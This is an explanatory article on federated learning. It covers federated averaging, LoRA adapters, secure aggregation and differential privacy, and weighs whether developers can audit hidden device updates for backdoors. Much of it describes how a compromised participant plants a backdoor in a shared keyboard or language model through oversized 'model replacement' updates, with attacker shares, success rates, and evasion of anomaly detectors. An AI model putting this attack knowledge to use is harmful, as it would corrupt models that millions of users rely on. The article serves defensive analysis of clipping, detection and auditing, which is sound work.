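# Auditing on-device model updates that the developer cannot see

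## How phones train a shared model without showing their updates

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, usually phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only an update, which is the change that training made to the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the model does). The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 with uses like phone keyboards in mind. The most useful training data for a keyboard is what people type, but that includes passwords and private messages, and few users would want a copy of it in a data centre.

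An update can still reveal information about its owner, so developers have added further protections. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what the developer releases. These protections also make it harder to investigate a participant suspected of tampering with the model, because an investigator would naturally look at that participant's update. Researchers disagree about how much safety review is still possible, and much of the disagreement is about the details of how these protections work.

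Google has the best-documented deployments. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart compose in Google's Gboard keyboard; suggested replies in Android Messages; text selection on Android; and spoken keyword detection for Google's voice assistant. Apple also runs a production system, and has used federated analytics, a related technique that collects statistics instead of training a model, to identify iconic scenes for its Photos app. Meta's system works asynchronously, so it does not have to wait for a whole group of phones to finish.

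### One round of training

The algorithm that most systems use, in some variant, is federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set it out as a repeating round:

1. The server picks a random group of the available devices and sends each one the current model.
2. Each device trains that model on its own examples, in the ordinary way, by repeatedly nudging the weights in whatever direction reduces the error.
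3. Each device returns its update. The examples stay on the device.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each in proportion to the number of examples behind it, and applies the average to the old model.

Write $w_t$ for the shared weights at round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from device $k$, $n_k$ for the number of examples on that device and $n$ for the total across the group. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

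Suppose three phones with 100, 100 and 200 examples compute changes of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1 to the same weight. The shared weight moves by (40 − 20 + 20) / 400, which is +0.1. The phones report their own example counts, and the server has no data of its own to check them against.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't always work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Every round of federated averaging begins from a common model, so the networks being averaged share their starting weights.

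*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for training models on phones. A phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Tens of thousands may check in during a given window, and the server typically picks a few hundred. Between 6% and 10% drop out, so the server invites about 130% of the number it needs, and it abandons the round if too few report in time. One Gboard model for next-word prediction, with 1.4 million weights, trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, against 13.0% for the older model it was compared with.

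Two choices in that system affect review even before any cryptography is added. First, the server keeps incoming updates in memory and writes nothing to permanent storage until it has added them up. Google's engineers did this partly so that an intruder in the data centre would find no log of individual updates, but it also leaves no log for investigators to examine later. Second, phones participate anonymously. The system checks that a device and its app are genuine without tying the contribution to a user.

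### Adapters for language models

A keyboard model with 1.4 million weights is tiny next to the language models that now write text, which have hundreds of millions to billions of weights, or far more. Retraining all of those weights on a phone and uploading a change to each one is mostly infeasible. The usual workaround is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the phone trains while the large model stays fixed.

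The standard kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA takes such a matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, leaves it untouched, and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is a small number called the rank. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model Hu and colleagues used as their large test case, a typical matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, $A$ and $B$ together hold 98,304 numbers, roughly 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, so the file to store shrank even more, from 350 GB to 35 MB. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original.

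Using adapters changes little about a round of federated learning. As *Thermo-FL* (2026) describes it, each selected device starts from the current shared adapter, trains it on private data and returns the change in the adapter's weights. The server then aggregates those changes into the shared adapter. For a language model, the update a reviewer would like to see is therefore a change to $A$ and $B$.

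Adapters do not remove the memory problem, because training also has to keep the intermediate results of the computation, which grow with the length of the text. *CooperLLM* (2026) reports that, on texts of about a thousand tokens (word fragments), full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model takes over 106 GB of memory and LoRA takes about 24.6 GB. In its emulated fleet of 200 devices with between 4 and 64 GB each, none could do full fine-tuning and a quarter could use LoRA. *SMELL* (2026) estimates that a similar model needs around 145 GB at sixteen thousand tokens, even with LoRA.

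Tests on physical devices are rarer. Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeFlowerTune*, ran the whole procedure on four models of Android phone and one type of small NVIDIA computer. Plain averaging of LoRA adapters worked for models of 270 million and 500 million weights and ran out of memory at 1 billion. Where it did run, it was worth doing. On a yes-or-no question-answering test the half-billion-weight model rose from 63.2% to 77.7%, while the local-only baseline, without any pooling, reached 72.0%. Getting to 75% took about twelve and a half hours. (They left iPhones out because iOS tends to kill long-running, memory-hungry background jobs.)

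In 2024, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on customers' phones at 10 to 20 million weights, and thought that billions would remain out of reach even with adapters. The newer result raises the 10 to 20 million figure, though in a test bed that is some way from a product, and models with billions of weights remain about as far out of reach as before. The limit on phones is also one reason Daly and colleagues proposed moving the heavy computation into enclaves (processor-protected memory that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read). Google changed its design in that direction in 2026.

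### Secure aggregation

A model update can reveal much of the data it was computed from. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model that has at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary, a weight that changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who can see which of those weights changed can list the words the user typed. To compute the average, the server needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of the example counts, so the paper's protocol gives it those sums and hides each phone's update and count.

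The protocol hides each device's update with random masks that cancel when the updates are added together. Say three devices hold updates of 5, −2 and 4. Every pair of devices agrees on a secret random number. Devices 1 and 2 agree on 10, devices 1 and 3 on 3, and devices 2 and 3 on 7. Within each pair, the lower-numbered device adds the secret to its update and the other subtracts it. A real update is a list of thousands or millions of numbers, and the protocol treats each one the same way.

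| Device | True update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +10, +3 | 18 |
| 2 | −2 | −10, +7 | −5 |
| 3 | 4 | −3, −7 | −6 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The server receives 18, −5 and −6, none of which resembles the update behind it, and adds them to get the correct total, 7. With numbers this small, a masked value still gives hints about the update. The real protocol draws each mask uniformly from a fixed range and lets the arithmetic wrap around, like hours on a clock, so a masked value on its own looks random. Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so the server relays the messages each pair uses to set up a short shared secret. Each phone in the pair then expands that secret into a mask as long as the update.

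If a phone loses its connection partway through, the masks no longer cancel. Suppose device 3 drops out after all the devices have agreed on masks. The server holds 18 and −5, which add up to 13, but the true sum of the two remaining updates is 3. The extra 10 comes from the two masks that device 3 should have cancelled. To handle dropouts, each device splits its secrets into pieces at the start and sends them, encrypted, to the others. A large enough group can rebuild a secret from its pieces, while a smaller group can learn nothing about it. In a three-user example in *LightSecAgg* (2021), any two of the three pieces are enough. Devices 1 and 2 send their pieces to the server, which rebuilds the missing masks and subtracts 10 to get the correct sum of 3.

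That repair creates a weakness. Suppose device 3 was merely slow, and its −6 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks of 3 and 7. The server can add them back and read the true update, 4. To prevent this, each device also adds a second, private mask, say 20 for device 3, which would make its message 14 instead of −6. The late message then yields 24, which is still masked. The server may collect the pieces of a device's pairwise masks if the device dropped out, or the pieces of its private mask if it stayed, but honest phones never supply both. Against an honest-but-curious server (one that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can), this protection holds as long as rebuilding a secret takes pieces from more than half of the devices. A server that lies about who dropped out calls for a higher threshold. A fully malicious server could still fill the group with fake devices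 to single somebody out, which Daly and colleagues describe as an open problem.

The design of Google's 2019 production system affects what a reviewer can do. Once a phone had uploaded its masked update, the server could not remove it; either the sum included that update or the entire aggregation failed. The computation required also grew with the square of the number of devices, which limited a group to a few hundred. Google therefore ran the protocol separately in several groups, each of some minimum size, and added the group totals without masking them, so the server could see each group's total as well as the grand total. Later versions of the protocol can handle thousands of devices per round, and larger groups produce less detailed sums.

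*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Apple researchers, proposes another way to do this. Each phone splits its number into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers, which independent parties are supposed to run. Our three devices might split 5 into 12 and −7, −2 into 3 and −5, and 4 into −9 and 13. The first server's total is 6, the second's is 1, and together they make 7. Each phone sends only a single message, and there are no masks to rebuild. However, users must trust the two operators not to pool what their servers receive. An anonymising network also hides from the servers which phones took part.

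### Differential privacy

The sum of many users' updates can also reveal information about one of them. If a single user types an unusual phrase often enough, the shared model may learn to complete it, and anyone with a copy of the model might then be able to extract it. Differential privacy addresses this by setting a numerical limit on how much one person's data can affect the model.

Take two collections of user data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them lacks everything belonging to a single person. Let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, so that it yields a range of possible models with various probabilities. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the level of users if, for every such pair, whichever of the two comes first, and every set $S$ of possible results,

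$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Anything an observer might see in the released model would have been nearly as likely if any one person had never taken part. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the closer the two probabilities are. $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main bound fails. It matters that the guarantee covers everything belonging to a single person, because a guarantee about one sentence at a time would do little for somebody who typed the same secret on forty different days.

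Developers first cap each person's contribution by clipping, or shrinking any update whose overall size exceeds a fixed limit. They then add enough random noise to mask a contribution of that size. Whom the user has to trust depends on who adds the noise, and there are broadly three arrangements.

The server can add the noise after summing the updates. This gives the best model for a given $\varepsilon$, but users have to trust the server to do it. Google has trained more than thirty Gboard language models this way, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and $\delta$ of one in ten billion, according to Daly and colleagues. The lowest $\varepsilon$ allows a probability to change by a factor of about 2.7, and the highest by a factor of nearly 900,000. The higher factor is a worst-case bound, and actual leakage tends to be far smaller.

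At the other extreme, each device can add enough noise to its own report to make it private before anyone else sees it. This requires almost no trust, but it reduces accuracy so much that Talwar and colleagues treat it mainly as something to improve on.

In distributed differential privacy, each device clips its update and adds a little noise, too little to protect the update alone, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the noisy total. Noise accumulates in the sum, so when 400 devices contribute independently, each can add a twentieth of the noise that the total needs. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, report that Google trained Android's text-selection models this way. The formal guarantee was weak, with $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds, so they also measured how well the models remembered planted test strings, and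 found that the noise cut memorisation by more than half. Talwar and colleagues calculate that hiding which phones took part in a round can, for typical settings, reduce an $\varepsilon$ of about 100 to about 1. This gain depends on withholding the list of participants, and a reviewer would like to have that list.

### Updates that feed a shared model and adapters that stay home

The updates described so far all leave the phone, but a phone can also train an adapter on its owner's data and keep it. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents software for doing this on ordinary Android phones. The researchers tried it with a campus health assistant, which adapts a small language model to one user's record of sleep, heart rate, walking and screen time and then answers that user's questions. The raw records remain on the phone. Each phone trains alone, and the researchers left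 the federated version for later.

Shared updates and personal adapters use much the same mathematics and are easily confused in discussions of "on-device fine-tuning", but they pose different problems. A shared update is combined with hundreds of others, and a diluted form of it reaches every phone that receives the next model, so one bad participant can affect strangers. The developer at least has the sum of the updates and the resulting model. A personal adapter that goes wrong, perhaps because somebody planted examples among the user's messages, affects only one person. But the developer doesn't receive even a sum, and nothing it could test centrally contains what the phone learned, so methods that inspect sums or finished shared models can't detect the problem.

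### What a safety review can examine

When phones train a shared model, reviewers worry most about a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs while the model otherwise works normally. A keyboard with a backdoor might suggest sensible words except after one company's name, where it suggests a phrase that an attacker chose. A participant could in principle plant a backdoor in the shared model by submitting a crafted update, without access to the developer's systems.

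In ordinary centralised training, someone looking for a backdoor can inspect the training data, the individual contributions (who supplied which data or which change to the weights), the training code, the finished model, and the model's behaviour in use. The privacy layers restrict access to some of these more than others.

| What a reviewer might examine | Federated learning alone | With secure aggregation | With differential privacy | Personal adapter kept on the phone |
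|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Individual contributions | Visible to the server, briefly | Hidden; sums only | Blurred if devices add the noise; unchanged if the server does | Hidden; no sum either |
| Training code | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Finished model | Visible | Visible | Visible, with noise in the weights | Base model visible, adapter hidden |
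| Behaviour in use | Tests and summary statistics | Tests and summary statistics | Tests and summary statistics | Hidden unless the user reports it |

Because the data stays on the phone, the developer can't see anything in the first row, and no later layer restores that access. Google's engineers use substitutes, such as Wikipedia text in place of text that people typed. They can use these to check whether the training code runs properly, but not to find out what a particular participant trained on.

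Secure aggregation uses masks to hide each phone's submitted model from the server. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that this lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that simple checks of the model are unlikely to catch the attack because the server may not have data to validate against. Differential privacy obstructs a reviewer less than its reputation might suggest, because when the server adds the noise, it still receives the same inputs as it would without the noise.

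"Visible" in the code row means that reviewers can read the code for a training task, not that every phone runs it. Under the rules that Bonawitz and colleagues described in 2019, Google's server accepted a task only if engineers had built it from auditable, peer-reviewed code and it had passed its tests in simulation and on every software version it was meant to support. An honest phone will run that code, but an attacker who controls a phone can run something else. Daly and colleagues write that verifying which code a device is running is possible but difficult.

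Before adopting a newly trained model, Google compared it with the existing one in live experiments on users' phones, and relied on those experiments to show whether the new model was worse. For the text-selection models, even the performance statistics went through secure aggregation, so engineers saw only totals. Such comparisons are good at catching a general drop in quality, but a backdoor triggered by one rare input would hardly change the averages. The developer would have to test the finished model specifically for such a backdoor.

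## The case that hidden updates cannot be audited

The best-known argument that hidden updates cannot be audited comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues at Cornell Tech. They argued that any participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model, and that with secure aggregation the developer can't detect this or tell who did it. They simulated the attack, and it worked with very few attackers. Google's engineers cited the paper when they described their production system in 2019.

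### The argument

The argument starts from the number of participants. A keyboard model may train on millions of phones whose owners nobody vets, and malware can take over the learning software on some of those phones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think that nobody can ensure every participant is honest at this scale. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google wrote that checking for genuine devices and apps gives some protection against compromised phones, but they left aside the possibility of somebody using large numbers of unmodified phones to steer a model.

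The server also can't verify how a phone produced its update. It receives only a list of numbers, and honest training on the owner's data is just one way to produce them. This makes a compromised phone more dangerous than a phone with poisoned data (training examples planted to teach a model unwanted behaviour). Poisoned examples still have to pass through the ordinary training code, which limits how they can change the weights. An attacker who controls the phone can change the training or edit the weights directly, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues called model poisoning.

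Secure aggregation then stops the server from seeing individual updates, so the server can't compare them, reject a suspicious one or trace it to a phone. Other researchers accept this part of the argument. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, lists among the protocol's limitations that it can't force participants to submit well-formed inputs. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that the server can't trace an update to its source, and recommends that researchers who design a new defence state what kind of system it needs.

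The developer can still test the finished model, but a backdoor barely changes its scores on ordinary quality measures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of modern neural networks, which can learn a backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy elsewhere. Ordinary inputs from an innocent user can also trigger many of the backdoors they studied, so the attacker doesn't have to be involved when the model misbehaves.

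Official advice still contains the conflict. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a 2025 European Union briefing by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency, suggests countering poisoned data by looking for statistical outliers among the updates from individual devices. Two pages later it suggests protecting confidentiality with secure aggregation, which would hide those updates.

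### What one oversized update can do

Suppose 100 phones each submit one number and the server takes the plain average. If an attacker's phone submits 1,000 where an honest phone would have submitted 0, the average rises by 10, whatever the other 99 phones submit. In model replacement, one participant's oversized update outweighs the others in the same way, and the new shared model ends up close to one the attacker chose.

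Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two simulated systems. In one, 100 participants trained an image classifier, 10 per round. In the other, 83,293 Reddit users represented phone owners and trained a next-word predictor on their own posts, 100 per round. They measured the backdoor success rate, the share of triggering inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

When the attacker controlled a single participant in a single round, the backdoor's success rate rose almost immediately to 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded at varying speeds as updates from honest participants overwrote it, but even a fairly poor one worked for more than 20 rounds. Poisoned data alone failed to plant a backdoor in the same single-round test.

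An attacker who controls more participants takes part in more rounds and can renew the backdoor. In word prediction, controlling about 0.01% of participants, or roughly eight Reddit users, gave the backdoor an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. This was considerably higher than the model's accuracy on ordinary words, which was at most about 20%. In image classification, an attacker who controlled 1% of participants did as well as one who controlled 20% but could only poison their data.

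For word prediction, the paper gives two figures for the share of participants that data poisoning would need. The share is 0.5% in the introduction (400 of 80,000) and 2.5% in the results section (about 2,000). An attacker who controls the update itself would therefore need between 50 and 250 times fewer participants.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) also concludes, in its guide to attacks on machine learning, that most backdoors of this kind disappear unless the attacker's devices take part regularly.

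### Why an unusual update is weak evidence of malice

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also argued that filtering out unusual updates would be a problem even if someone found a way to inspect updates without giving up privacy. Federated learning is useful because people differ. A nurse who types drug names all day will push a keyboard model in a different direction from a teenager who writes in two languages, and the developer wants to learn from both. Each phone also holds little data, so its training picks up quirks as well as general patterns. A server that discards unusual updates will therefore discard many honest ones, including some of the variation the developer wants to learn from.

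When they replaced the average with a median, which takes the middle value for each weight and so ignores extremes, word-prediction accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. The loss isn't always that large. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) report an image test with 1,000 participants in which accuracy was 84.2% with a median and 86.6% with a plain average. Trimming the highest and lowest values before averaging did not reduce accuracy.

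Researchers have since measured how much honest updates differ. A common yardstick is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two updates and disregards their size:

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two updates change the weights in the same proportions, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021) trained a next-word model on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 50 participants in each round. On average, the participants' updates were almost at right angles to one another. An investigator looking for one phone whose update points away from the rest would find that the updates barely have a common direction.

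In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), when participants trained for a while on similar data before reporting, their updates pointed in almost the same direction, and methods that group similar updates could separate the malicious ones. The updates were less alike when the data differed. In a variant of federated learning where participants report after a single training step, many pairs of honest updates pointed in partly opposite directions, even with similar data. Outlier detection therefore has a fair chance when participants have similar data, but a developer should not expect similar data across phones.

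Model replacement can make an update unusually large, but Charles and colleagues found sudden jumps in size with no attacker at all. They trained a handwriting model repeatedly and counted a run as a failure if its accuracy on the training data at least halved in a single round. With training tuned for smaller groups, no runs failed with 10 participants per round, and 80% failed with 800. Each failure came with a spike in the size of the averaged update. Larger groups are more likely to include a few people whose data fits the current model badly, and those people's updates can be very large. Capping the size of the updates stopped the failures.

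Detectors have improved since 2018, but they still struggle with the variety among honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat several plausible anomaly detectors. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a different kind of detector, shows that malicious updates can be hard to spot among naturally diverse honest ones. In *FedSurrogate* (2026), Abacha and Cordeiro report that existing defences wrongly flag a substantial share of honest participants when the participants' data varies realistically.

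*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) measures the problem for FedMAST, a recent detector that can see every update. In one set of simulations, FedMAST held the backdoor success rate to about 2% and kept the model's ordinary accuracy above 95%, but it also rejected between 24% and 29% of the honest updates. These errors were concentrated among a few participants whose natural variation resembled an attack. For the five worst-affected portions of the data, FedMAST rejected 82% to 93% of the honest updates.

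Those results may be acceptable for a filter. The model stayed accurate without the rejected updates, although the people who sent them had little influence on it. The results are much less useful for finding a culprit. Suppose one phone in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector always catches it but also flags 24% of honest phones. Out of 10,000 updates, it will flag the malicious one and about 2,400 honest ones. To clear the honest phones, an investigator would have to look at the private data that the system exists to protect.

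### What the argument assumes

Secure aggregation provably hides each update from the server, but some checks on a hidden update may still be possible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues allowed that the protocol itself could test updates for anomalies as it added them up, but they called doing so securely and efficiently a difficult open problem. Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, still describe combining secure aggregation with resistance to malicious participants as challenging, though they propose a way to do it. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) notes that stronger privacy often removes the information a filter needs.

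It is reasonable to assume that some participants will be malicious, but how many matters a good deal. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that research on attacks often assumes an unrealistic number of malicious participants. An attacker with 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations, for example, would control 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at about 0.01% of participants for attackers who control the phone's software, and 0.1% for attackers who only poison its data.

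A share of 0.01% was also enough in the Reddit experiment, where it meant eight people, but for Gboard it would mean 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, which puts the hardware alone at $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to break into each phone's software, avoid Google's abuse detection and keep up with frequent changes to the training tasks. An attacker could instead take over other people's phones, but could use that access to make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

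This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary criminals will bother, but a few million dollars may not be much to an attacker who wants to influence what millions of people read or type. The single-round attack also needs only one selected phone, so the percentage matters mainly to an attacker who wants the backdoor to last. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, not backdoors, so their finding that simple defences protect production systems can't be assumed to apply to an attack that leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

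NIST also considers poisoning attacks difficult to carry out in the real world. The documented cases in its guide are a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in under a day, attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and a malware-scanning service that attackers fed with misleading samples. In each case, people sent bad data to a system that kept learning, and none involved a crafted update from a phone. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a backdoor that worked as intended would be hard to notice.

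A more serious weakness is that the main experiments did not limit the size of updates. In the average of 100 numbers, capping each number at 1 would reduce the attacker's effect from 10 to 0.01. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that clipping updates and adding a little noise mitigated backdoor attacks without hurting overall performance, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy weakened the attack but also reduced accuracy. Under secure aggregation, the server would also need some assurance that each phone had applied the limit.

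The models were small as well, with 2.7 million weights for images and 10 million for words. This is hardly an objection for keyboards, since the Gboard model Google described in 2019 had only 1.4 million weights. It matters more for adapters on large language models, which need their own attack experiments.

The experiments also included no check between training a model and using it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round. They compare the backdoor to other security flaws, which are dangerous even if patched later. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, a phone in a production system uses one model while it helps to train another. A backdoor that fades before the developer releases the new model therefore harms nobody. The delay before release helps much less against an attacker who can keep renewing the backdoor.

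An uncapped attack can also show up in the total. If the average of 100 numbers normally stays near zero and then jumps by 10, the server can detect the jump but not the entry that caused it. It could discard the whole round and continue from the previous model. The failures in the handwriting experiment suggest that some of the discarded rounds would contain no attack. The server also still couldn't identify which phone to exclude from the next round.

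## The case that limiting each device's influence is enough

If no phone can change the shared model very much, the developer may not need to know which phone tried to. The single-round attack Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated worked because the attacker could make one update as large as they liked. Clipping removes that option by capping the size of every update.

Clipping also works when the developer can't see individual updates. Outlier detection compares updates with one another, so it needs access to all of them. With clipping, each phone can check its own update against a fixed limit and scale it down if necessary before masking it. Clipping also lets unusual users keep some influence. A nurse who types drug names all day may have her update scaled down, but it still moves the model in her direction, whereas a filter that flagged it as suspicious would discard it.

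### The arithmetic of a cap

The size of an update, written $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. With a cap of $C$, clipping replaces the update from device $k$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

An update made up of the numbers 3 and 4 has size 5. A cap of 1 scales it down to 0.6 and 0.8, keeping its direction but reducing its size to 1. An update already within the cap stays unchanged.

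When the server averages $n$ updates, each clipped to a maximum size $C$, each one contributes at most $C/n$. With 100 devices and a cap of 1, a single device can move the mean by at most 0.01, however it computed its update. This assumes equal weights. Federated averaging normally weights devices by the example counts they report, so the developer has to drop those weights or cap them as well.

The limit applies per round, and an attacker may take part in many rounds. If a share $f$ of all devices is malicious and the server picks devices at random, the attackers' average push per round is at most $fC$, however many devices the server picks. With a share of 0.01%, a cap of 1 and the 3,000 rounds that Google used for one keyboard model, the average pushes add up to about 0.3, even if they all point the same way and honest training undoes none of them. A single update at the cap would move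 the model further if the server applied it alone.

These figures measure how far the weights move, not how the model behaves afterwards. A small move in the right direction might be enough to create a backdoor, so the argument also depends on experiments.

### Caps against backdoors

Sun and colleagues tested caps on update size with a model that recognizes handwritten digits. They simulated 3,383 users with about 100 images each and trained on 30 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, controlled one participant in every round, and knew the cap. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the model's main task. A cap of 5 didn't stop it, but adding a small amount of random noise weakened it, again with little effect on the main task. Sun and colleagues chose the noise to hinder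 the attacker, and it was too weak to give meaningful privacy.

With 30 participants, those two caps let the attacker move the average by 0.1 or by 0.17 per round. That small difference separated a defence that worked alone from one that needed an additional measure. Sun and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the cap, and they warn that a better attack than theirs might be possible under one. A developer would have to choose the cap without knowing which backdoor an attacker will try.

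Honest participants provided some of the protection because they could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which helped undo the damage. The attack became less effective as the attackers' share of users fell below 1%.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeats the digit experiment and adds experiments on text. Without a defence, the digit backdoor worked about 88% of the time after 300 rounds. A cap of 5 with weak noise reduced this to 16% and hardly affected the main task. The defences worked less well on text. On Reddit comments, a cap alone left three backdoors working 60% to 70% of the time. On Twitter posts, a cap left a backdoor working 43% of the time, or 35% with weak noise added.

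Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tried clipping and noise together on their next-word model, with 1,000 participants per round. The attacker again knew the cap. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 50 participants in a round (5%), although it worked much better for some phrases than for others. In one set of tests, five of the ten backdoors needed an update too large for the cap. Clipping hindered the attack more than noise did, but the caps and noise levels that defeated the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

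So a cap interferes little with honest updates when they are clearly smaller than the update a backdoor needs, as they were for the digits. When the two are similar in size, any cap that stops the attacker also limits honest updates. Next-word prediction seems closer to this second case, which is a problem because keyboards are the main product that uses federated learning.

### How many devices an attacker could control

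Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% of devices the practical ceiling for break-ins. At that rate, a random group of 1,000 phones would contain one malicious phone every ten rounds on average, and would almost never contain 50. Even the smaller of the two shares that Sun and colleagues tested, 0.33%, is 33 times that ceiling.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then ran attacks at what they considered realistic levels, against a server that took the plain average with no cap. The table gives the model's accuracy.

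| Task | No attack | 0.1% of devices poison their data | 0.01% of devices control their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They describe this as highly robust, which overstates the result, since handwriting accuracy fell by ten points. Their results with simple defences are stronger. Even when attackers controlled 1% of devices, a hundred times the ceiling for break-ins, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings. Capping the size of updates worked as well as much more complex rules and did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. On the photo task, a model trained with capped updates scored 86.6%, the same as with plain averaging, while Krum, a well-known rule that keeps only the update closest to the others, scored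 46.9%. They also found that limiting how much data each device may contribute defended effectively against poisoned data.

All of these attacks were attempts to make the whole model worse, and a backdoor may be easier to plant. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy works against nearly every honest participant, because they are all training the model to do the main task well. A backdoor on a rare phrase meets much less resistance, since few honest phones have data that would correct it. Shejwalkar and colleagues call degrading the whole model the harder goal. Without a cap, 0.01% of participants were enough to plant a backdoor in the Reddit experiment. None of the experiments described here tests a backdoor on a language model with both that share of attackers and a cap.

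The 0.01% ceiling also depends on the assumption that production systems already block attackers who control large numbers of fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company with millions of fake participants should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning. That advice seems right, but it means the cap's safety depends partly on a separate security system.

### Differential privacy as a limit on attackers

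Differential privacy limits the effect of any one person's contribution, whether that person is a user with private data or an attacker. This limit covers every attack, including backdoors, while experiments cover only the attacks that somebody has tried.

For several attackers, the same definition applies repeatedly. Suppose a run $D$ includes two malicious devices. Removing the first changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. Removing the second does the same again, which gives a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ and an extra term of $(1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta$. If $D'$ is the run without any of $k$ malicious devices, then

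$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

Let $S$ be the set of models that contain the attacker's backdoor, and suppose honest training would produce such a model by accident once in a million runs. The next table shows the highest chance $k$ attackers could achieve, leaving out the small $\delta$ term.

| Malicious devices | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Factor at ε = 1 | Chance of the backdoor at ε = 1 |
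|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2.2 | 2,981 | about 0.3% |
| 14 | 4.1 | 1.2 million | no limit |

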